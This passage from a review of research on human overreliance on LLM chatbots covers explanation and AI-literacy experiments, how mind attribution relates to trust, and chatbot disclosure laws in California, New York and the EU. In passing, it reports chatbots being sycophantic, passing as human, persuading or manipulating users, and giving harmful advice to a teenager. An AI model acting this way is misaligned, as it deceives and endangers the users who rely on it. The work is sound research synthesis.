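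Failure was easier to detect in Weizenbaum's second script than it is in an LLM. The script could prompt the user for information about the ball because a specific fact was missing, and it could display a message that it hadn't understood when no rule fitted the sentence. An LLM can always produce a next word, so it never gets stuck in that way. But even the script could detect only missing information. If the user had typed in a wrong formula for the sphere, the program would presumably have calculated a wrong area with no warning. A chatbot that copies an incorrect deadline from a website has much the same problem, because the mistake is in its source.

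Users may also stop paying attention to warnings. Kim's participants answered eight questions in about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would still react to hedges after seeing many of them. But some results were discouraging. First-person hedges lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A few participants thought the system hedged to protect the company from liability, or because the AI wasn't allowed to give medical advice. People who read a warning as legal boilerplate have little reason to check the answer.

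Better models make this problem worse. Suppose a chatbot is right 96% of the time, and its warnings flag three-quarters of its wrong answers but also a quarter of its right ones. The models in Steyvers's experiments could tell right answers from wrong ones about that well. Out of 1,000 answers, the chatbot would flag 30 of the 40 wrong ones and 240 of the 960 right ones. A user who checked all 270 flagged answers would find that the chatbot was right eight times out of nine.

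The warnings would still be informative, because only 10 of the 730 unmarked answers would be wrong, or 1.4% instead of 4%. But a user who checks only the marked answers would accept all ten.

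## Whether explaining how language models work changes beliefs or reliance

Researchers have compared LLM users who had learned how the models work with users who hadn't, which Weizenbaum never did with ELIZA. The most direct test is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed people short videos about LLMs, then measured what mental capacities people attributed to the models and, in a second experiment, how often people followed a model's answers.

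### Three videos about the same technology

The first experiment, in November 2024, had 470 participants, all American adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computing. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes. All three had the same narrator and explained that LLMs learn from huge amounts of text, but the main part differed:

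- The machine video explained next-word prediction. It took the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and described how an LLM weighs the earlier words, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and picks one of the likeliest, such as "beach".
- The tool video described what LLMs are useful for and gave tips on writing requests.
- The companion video presented LLMs as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

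The researchers modelled the three on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Afterwards, everyone rated from one to seven how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video gave LLMs an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. The difference remained without the five capacities the video mentioned, so these viewers weren't simply repeating what they had heard. They rated LLMs higher on thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and on feeling (2.15 against 1.62).

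The machine video didn't measurably lower the ratings, although Weizenbaum's argument implies that it should have. The ratings for feelings had little room to fall, because most were already near the bottom of the scale. But the ratings for thinking were above the midpoint and had plenty of room to fall. The wording of the explanation may be one reason they didn't. The narrator calls the first stage of prediction "context understanding" and says that a mechanism helps the LLM "pay attention" to clues. Viewers could reasonably have taken this as an account of how the model thinks, as some people seem to have done with the live diagram of the robot R5.

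The machine video did change how people felt about LLMs. Compared with people who saw no video, its viewers were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale) and felt more positive about LLMs overall (4.98 against 4.48, also out of seven). Their trust in what LLMs produce was between that of the tool group (the highest, at 4.77) and the companion group (the lowest, at 4.31). An explanation meant to make people more careful could therefore make them more comfortable instead.

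Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings. Average confidence was 4.95 among those who saw a video and 4.47 among those who didn't. The companion video and the machine video left people with different beliefs about the same models, so this extra confidence can't have come entirely from their beliefs becoming more accurate.

### Whether viewers followed wrong answers

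In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new people and then tested their reliance with a task from a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question appeared beside a paragraph that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o but attributed to an invented LLM called Theta.

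Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, separately, half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then stated that the government had completely banned diving there, and then described licensed diving tours.

The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. People who saw no video agreed with it 76% of the time, compared with 75% in the machine group, 74% in the tool group and 77% in the companion group. Nor did people agree less when Theta was wrong. They agreed with about 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, though this gap could be due to chance ($p = 0.056$) or to questions on which most people's intuitions are wrong. Their final answers were right about 45% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

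People did notice contradictions, and those who had seen the machine video reacted to them most strongly:

| | Followed consistent answers | Followed self-contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine video | 87% | 57% |
| All four groups | 85% | 62% |

The effect of a contradiction depended on whether people had seen the machine video, which statisticians call an interaction. A contradiction lowered agreement by 23 points across all the groups but by 30 points among those who had seen that video. The video seems to have made them more sensitive to a visible flaw. It didn't make them warier of Theta in general, since they followed consistent answers at least as often as everyone else did.

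This is the best evidence that explaining how an LLM works can change what people do with its answers. The change was not clearly a step towards calibrated trust, because half of the self-contradictory answers in this experiment were correct, so a contradiction didn't help people judge accuracy. Across the groups, people were right about 45% of the time whether or not Theta had contradicted itself. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better warning, and someone who responded by looking up the answer would benefit.

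Consistent errors are a bigger problem. People who watched the machine video followed 87% of the consistent answers, and half of those were wrong. The video's script never mentions that LLMs make mistakes, so viewers had to infer this from what they had learned about probability and word choice. If they did, it helped them only with answers that had visible faults.

The interaction effect needs replication. Chen and colleagues predicted that the videos would change how often people agreed with Theta overall, but this prediction failed. The interaction is significant ($p = 0.012$), but it comes from one experiment with one explanation, which participants watched minutes before the task. The questions were trivia with nothing at stake. The researchers also excluded anyone who used LLMs more than twice a week, so the results may not apply to the people who rely on chatbots most.

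Using Theta had a clearer effect on beliefs than the machine video did. Chen and colleagues had some people rate LLMs' mental capacities before the questions and others afterwards. In the companion group, the average rating for thinking was 5.83 among people who hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 among those who had. In the tool group, it was 5.33 and 4.79. The ratings for feeling didn't change, and neither rating changed significantly across all four groups together. But the pattern fits Weizenbaum's suggestion that people lower their opinion of a conversational partner after seeing its bad replies.

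### Showing ten answers instead of one

The machine video describes how an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people this variation directly in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. They suspected that seeing one answer at a time, as in a human conversation, leads users to think the model has one definite answer in mind. So they gave 19 people, mostly graduate students, ten GPT-4 answers to the same question at once. Each person also saw a single answer, and another set of ten with similar passages marked in colour.

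The format had no significant effect on participants' questionnaire scores for trust or for how human-like the system seemed. With 19 participants, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Most of them also had little tendency to see machines as human to begin with.

In interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from seeing varied answers to the same question. One participant saw that the answers to a logic puzzle disagreed and decided the system had "no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the variety of facts showed how knowledgeable the system was, "whether some of the facts are true or not". A third said the variety made the system more like a person, because a person who was asked the same thing ten times would also vary the wording.

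Agreement between answers could also mislead people, because models can repeat a mistake. One person who saw ten matching answers about the density of Jupiter concluded that the model was probably drawing on a reliable source. Another said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer stayed the same. The logic puzzle involved three women, of whom only Clarissa could have an elder brother. In one set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

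The ten answers accurately showed how the model behaves, but not what people should infer from it. Someone who knows that an LLM picks its words partly at random might treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of error or of creativity. To use the display well, people would need to know how often the majority answer is right for that kind of question, which is information about the model's performance.

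### Teaching AI literacy

A five-minute video may be too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes teaching people how AI systems work and what they can and can't do, and giving them plain summaries of how well the systems perform. Tully and colleagues had measured what people already knew about AI. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 tried to increase such knowledge, so they can help show whether teaching helps people tell good answers from bad ones or only makes them warier.

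The clearest example of an explanation failing to reduce over-reliance is a small trial in Estonia. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of its mistakes, and gave advice on using it. The shorter one only introduced ChatGPT. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

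| | Short introduction | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in overreliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant ($p = 0.025$). Students who read the longer text made the right choice about whether to follow ChatGPT 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others.

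Students who read the longer text felt they had learned significantly more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations. They also took no longer to decide whether to accept a recommendation. So they may have gained a general reason to doubt ChatGPT but no better method for checking its recommendation on a particular puzzle. A trial with 36 students can't establish this, but the third view of how to protect users would predict it.

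Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier ones. Chiang and Yin found in an experiment that a short text warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute literacy text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin told people when the system was likely to fail, which is more useful than a general call for suspicion. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which an AI's advice about classifying images got worse as the session went on. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

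More active teaching has had better results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as an LLM in training. They predict the next word, then imitate example answers, then choose the reply that would earn the higher reward. The researchers randomly assigned 274 adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a particular hotel. No real money changed hands.

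The odds that the chatbot would persuade someone were 42% lower among people who had played the game than among people who had watched the video. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in the odds could be as small as 4% or as large as 65%.

Stated trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Neither trust nor scores on an AI literacy questionnaire predicted who would resist persuasion, so the game must have worked in some way that the questionnaires did not measure. It may have taught people to recognise persuasion, since it included examples of manipulation and required players to write persuasive messages themselves. Players might have learned more from writing those messages than from predicting the next word.

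It's also unclear whether players became more discerning. The game made the chatbot less successful with the charity and the hotel, as well as with the pointless request for money. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61), which hints that they were somewhat more discerning. But there is no correct answer to a request for a donation, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance.

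The best sign of discernment comes from teaching in schools. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how LLMs generate text and why they make mistakes, then had pupils practise predicting whether a request would get a good answer, judging the answer and revising the request. Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these secretly left out information the chatbot needed.

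Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. They accepted nearly as many of the complete requests as the others did (74.4% against 79.2%). After using an incomplete request, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and scored modestly higher on the science problems.

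The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not individual pupils at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop were absent for the test, and those who took it may have been more diligent. The workshop also taught several things at once. To find out whether explaining how LLMs work made a difference, researchers would need a third group that practised judging answers without hearing the explanation.

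*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes a different benefit of training, which is better advice from the chatbot. LLMs tend to adopt a user's mistakes instead of correcting them, so people who start with a poor answer get poor advice. In the paper's preliminary results, training users in AI literacy and in writing requests made the chatbot less likely to repeat a user's wrong ranking, though it didn't eliminate the problem. A user could get this benefit by not revealing a guess before asking a question, without becoming any better at spotting errors afterwards.

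The trials differ too much to rank their methods, but the more successful ones gave people something to do. Chen's machine video, which came closest to purely explaining the mechanism, left overall reliance unchanged. Knowing more about AI may also bring overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. This correlation doesn't show that teaching causes overconfidence, but it is a reason to test what people can do after a course instead of asking how much they feel they learned.

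### Whether seeing a mind leads to trust

Stopping people from attributing a mind to a chatbot would reduce overreliance only if mind attribution helped to cause it.

In a 2023 survey of a representative sample of Americans, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT was conscious. People who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. *CompanionSim* (2026) also reports that frequent users of AI saw chatbots as more human-like, even after accounting for expertise. These correlations don't fit well with Heyselaar's expectation that the social response will fade with familiarity, although seeing chatbots as human-like may lead people to use them more.

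Colombatto and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs were related to following a chatbot's advice. They asked 410 people 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, people saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. When the advice differed from their answer, people switched 58% of the time. This left their accuracy practically unchanged, at 63%.

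Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence averaged 59, and the ten related to experience, such as fear, averaged 12.

People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more subjective experience to it took its advice somewhat less often. Ratings of consciousness had a very weak negative correlation with taking advice ($r = -0.10$), and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one. They suggest that people may see an emotional adviser as volatile or biased. Another explanation may be that people who attribute feelings to ChatGPT differ in other ways. For example, those who often used companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice.

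People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general ($r = 0.25$), but they didn't follow it more in the task. A questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested that they relied on it more.

People who happened to receive more accurate advice weren't significantly more likely to accept it. They never learned the right answers during the task, so they had little basis for judging the advice except their general opinion of ChatGPT.

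*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how a chatbot's behaviour affects people's trust in it and how human it seems. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of certain qualities, and 115 people talked to the different versions and rated them on seven-point scales. For about half of the participants, the versions differed in warmth and competence. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Going from minimal to maximal warmth made it seem more human by 1.3 points and raised trust by 0.6.

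The other participants received versions of the chatbot that differed in cognitive empathy (working out what somebody feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Both made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust, by about half a point. Kadambi and colleagues measured stated trust, not reliance, and it is reasonable to trust a competent chatbot more than an incompetent one. But their results agree with Colombatto's finding that people base trust mainly on apparent ability.

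*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) also found, across several countries, that making chatbots more human-like led people to see them as more human but didn't significantly increase their stated trust or trusting behaviour.

Chen's experiments fit the same pattern. The companion video raised ratings of how much LLMs think and feel, but its viewers reported less trust than viewers of the tool video. They also followed Theta about as often as everyone else. In the second experiment, people who attributed more thinking to LLMs followed Theta more often, but there was no detectable link between attributing more feeling and following Theta.

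The link between ratings for thinking and agreement with Theta was also small. If it were causal, the half-point rise in ratings that the companion video produced in the first experiment would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. An experiment of this size would be unlikely to detect that, so the equal agreement rates don't rule out a slight effect. But they do suggest that a video that lowered the ratings by half a point would have prevented very little overreliance.

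Beliefs about a chatbot's motives may matter more. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives at all. One version of the experiment used an LLM and another used a rule-based program like ELIZA, but within each version everyone talked to the same chatbot. Those who believed that it cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was weaker with the rule-based program, perhaps because it gave people less to support their beliefs. These ratings don't show whether people who thought the chatbot cared would have followed its mistakes. Believing that an adviser is on one's side is also different from believing that it has feelings, and gives people a more direct reason to take its advice.

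Attributing intelligence to a chatbot and attributing feelings to it shouldn't be grouped together as "seeing a mind". In both experiments that measured the two separately, people who thought the system more intelligent followed its factual answers more often. People who attributed more feelings to it either followed its answers less often or showed no detectable difference. Convincing users that a chatbot feels nothing is therefore unlikely to make them reject more of its false answers. Convincing them that it is unintelligent might, but they would probably reject more true answers too, and the machine video didn't convince participants that the system was unintelligent.

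Colombatto and colleagues point out that people may care more about an adviser's capacity for emotion when they ask about a relationship or their mental health than when they compare the populations of Colombia and Germany. Some of Kadambi's participants asked the chatbot for relationship advice, but the researchers recorded how much they trusted it, not whether they would have acted on bad advice.

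## Whether reminders that a chatbot is not human protect users

Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure, a simpler safeguard than a video or a workshop. California, New York and the European Union all require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, and the two states also require reminders. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a machine when she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

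### What the laws require

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition probably takes in some general-purpose chatbots too, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. SB 243 creates two separate duties to inform users:

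- If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it isn't. This applies to users of any age.
- If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must also remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

An adult using a chatbot that is obviously not human may therefore never see a notice. An earlier draft would have required operators to notify users at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

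On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a second law, known as Adam's Law, that replaces the rules for minors. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three-hour reminder and requires operators to give a notice in language suited to children and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions". The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027 but the new notice only on 1 July, so operators will apparently have no duty to remind children for those six months. From July, default settings will also limit children to one hour per session, which is too short for a three-hour reminder to appear.

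New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers adults as well as children. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user "is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

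New York's law covers fewer products than California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant every night might get no reminder.

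Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, "unless this is obvious", as the European Commission puts it. People must get this information by their first interaction at the latest, but the article doesn't require reminders. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026).

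Two other articles of the AI Act come closer to requiring an explanation, but neither covers ordinary conversations with a chatbot, such as asking one whether to take out a loan. They do apply when a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, which the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the system's provider to give the bank instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and help staff interpret its output. Much of this is performance information in Lee and See's terms. Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to ask the bank what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

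These duties have little practical effect yet. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so applicants probably can't make much use of it before then.

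### People who don't know

Telling users that a chatbot isn't human can protect them only if the harm comes from their not knowing this or forgetting it. Some people don't know. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then judged which was which. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. Users in that position need to be told, because they can't work out the truth by paying attention.

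Disclosure can also change what people do. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls. When customers weren't told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

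This effect is far larger than any that the explanations of LLMs produced. It doesn't show that the customers' trust became better calibrated, because the chatbot was just as competent whether or not they knew what it was. But people may reasonably want to hang up on a sales chatbot however competent it is, and without the disclosure they didn't know they were talking to one. That is a good argument for a first notice, but not for a second one three hours later, when the customer already knows.

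A reminder that a chatbot is not human also gives users no information about its accuracy, since the best and worst chatbots are equally non-human. Disclaimers about reliability come closer to what users need. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested one, along with other ways of reducing overreliance, in an experiment where 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from an LLM. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at choosing which advice to follow.

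### People who know and become attached anyway

Most users of companion apps chose to download a chatbot. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and her colleagues analysed 582 posts from a Reddit forum for users of Replika, a companion app. People who post there know that Replika is an app, but some described emotional dependence much like that in human relationships, and some felt that Replika had needs of its own that they had to look after. The researchers were looking for harm to mental health, so the posts can't show how common such dependence is.

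A 2025 trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI provides better data. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants, who all knew they were using a chatbot, sent more than 300,000 messages.

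People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, used it in more problematic ways, and socialised less with other people. This held across all the voices and types of conversation. Those who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent. The assigned voice and type of conversation had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, people assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent.

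The link with heavy use is a correlation. Fang and colleagues assigned the type of conversation but not its length, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much dependence ChatGPT caused. It does show that people who all know they are talking to a chatbot can still differ a great deal in how dependent they become. A defender of reminders could reply that the heavy users stopped keeping this in mind during long conversations. To test that, researchers would have to remind some users and not others, which this trial didn't do.

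Reminders every three hours would also have missed many of these conversations. Someone who uses a chatbot for five minutes a day never sees the first three-hour reminder, and someone who uses it twenty times a day for ten minutes each time may not either, depending on what counts as a continuing interaction. In New York, that person would still see the daily notice.

Attachment isn't always harmful. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) compared regular users of companion chatbots with people who didn't use them. The users considered the relationship good for their social health, while the non-users thought such relationships harmful. Users who had a bad experience had probably quit before the study, and people may be poor judges of their own social health. Still, a lawmaker who has never used a companion chatbot is a non-user too, and may be trying to prevent something many users value.

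Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving harmful advice from ChatGPT. The case had little to do with forgetting that ChatGPT was not human, and a reminder would not have made the advice any less dangerous. Most of the new law accordingly deals with other things, such as crisis referrals, time limits and what a chatbot may encourage a child to do.

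### The argument that reminders can do harm

Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, made the case against reminders in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius told The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support" the intuitive idea that users would become less attached to a chatbot if they remembered what they were talking to. According to Michigan State University (2026), she and Campos-Castillo ask researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

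Their first argument is that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo explains that users expect a machine not to judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them, so they are more likely to confide in it and then become attached. If so, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human restates the reason they felt safe with it.

An experiment supports the first step. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and showed sadness more intensely. Turkle's 74-year-old similarly preferred a robot because it wouldn't criticise him. But Lucas's interviews were short, so the experiment can't show whether people who open up to a machine go on to depend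 on it.

Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) had 98 people talk about either their feelings or facts with a partner they believed was a chatbot or a person. A person actually wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings helped people as much, and made them feel as close to their partner, whether they thought it was a chatbot or a person. A study this small could have missed a modest difference.

In experiments by Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024), however, people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI, even though AI-written replies to accounts of their problems made them feel more heard than human-written ones. This could be evidence that labels weaken attachment, which is what lawmakers want. It also fits Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's second argument, that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could deepen the distress of lonely users who have nobody else to talk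 to.

University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports a warning that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. It quotes Campos-Castillo's reasoning that a reminder puts the companion out of reach in this reality, and that a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. She cites a young person who died by suicide and expressed such a wish in a final message. The message shows that a user can have this wish, but not that a reminder caused it or how often reminders would have that effect. This is a reason to study the risk before concluding that reminders are dangerous.

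Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect the effect of reminders to depend on the conversation, with less risk when it is less emotionally intense. A timer that triggers a reminder after three hours can't take account of this, so a user role-playing a space battle gets the same message as one describing a bereavement. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, where the two researchers would be most worried about them. It also calls for chatbots to stop mirroring delusions and to direct users at risk to human support. A chatbot that did those things well might help a distressed user whether or not it repeated that it was a machine.

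### What the case for reminders rests on

Reminders cost companies almost nothing, and a regulator can easily check whether they appear. Some users may need them. A person might start by playing along, as many of ELIZA's users did, and after weeks of conversation begin to wonder whether somebody is really there. A confused or delusional user might do so sooner. The evidence on people who already know neither rules out nor establishes a benefit for these users. But a notice shown to everybody also reaches the lonely users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The first notice is easier to defend than later reminders, because it corrects a mistake that experiments have shown people make.

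Children seem most likely to benefit from these reminders, and many of them use chatbots. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds with entities* cites a study in which a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction. One in ten found the conversations more satisfying than those with humans, and one in three would choose an AI companion over a human for a serious conversation. Teenagers who state this preference evidently already know that the companion is not human.

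The Dutch experiments with robots suggest that the content of the message matters. The children could already see that Nao was a robot, but their view of it changed only when they were told what it lacked. A legal notice that says only "not human" will probably have less effect.

A user can also know that a chatbot is software and still be wrong about whether it cares. Monti et al. (2026) describe research on social robots in which the deception is leading people to believe that the robot can return their affection. In their view, LLM chatbots can't reciprocate either, and a product marketed as "a companion who cares" appeals especially to lonely people. Reminding users that they are not talking to a human doesn't contradict that marketing.

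New rules for children restrict what chatbots can say. New York's governor signed a further law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits replies to minors suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive, feels human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. It applies to a much wider range of chatbots than the reminder law, which stays in force. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion when they talk to children.

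These rules may be hard to enforce, and experiments haven't shown that they will reduce dependence. But they address a weakness that no schedule of reminders can fix, because a companion chatbot can still tell users between reminders that it missed them. An adult in New York can read such messages for three hours after a reminder that their companion is not human.

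## Whether explanations attached to answers reduce overreliance

A reminder that a chatbot is not human applies equally to its right and wrong answers. An explanation attached to a single answer could help the user more by exposing a faulty step or a claim the user knows to be false. Researchers tested such explanations on simpler AI systems for years before LLM chatbots became popular. They usually found that explanations either made people agree with the AI more often or made no difference. They rarely found that explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

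### Explanations before chatbots

The closest modern equivalent to reading ELIZA's script comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a formula that multiplied facts about each flat, such as its floor area, by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants could see these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two facts or eight, but its predictions were the same either way.

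People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what price it would give, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions for ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact version, although following them would have improved their estimates. The formula also made a large mistake on an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, adding \$350,000 per bathroom, or \$1,050,000 in total. Anyone who could see the formula could have spotted this, yet in the first two experiments these people corrected the price less than those who couldn't see it.

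Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from unusual flats. In the last experiment, they added a note warning people which flats were unusual, without explaining the formula any further, and the difference essentially disappeared.

Explanations of single answers have also disappointed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people, and the AI was about as accurate as they were. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument.

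The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. For the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as one would expect if it simply made them agree with the AI more. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

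If an AI is usually right, people can make more right decisions just by agreeing with it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared simple and more detailed displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the most detailed display, people followed 77.4% of its right advice, compared with 67.8% for the simplest. But they overrode only 35.4% of its wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Their share of right decisions rose from about 62% to 67%, although they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

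People may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In the 1970s, Ellen Langer found that people were more willing to let a stranger go first at a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even the empty reason that they had to make copies. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a program that recommended food, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They divided 30 people into groups that got no explanation, a real one, or one that contained no information. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But the groups were too small to rule out a considerable difference, and the result concerns trust rather than reliance.

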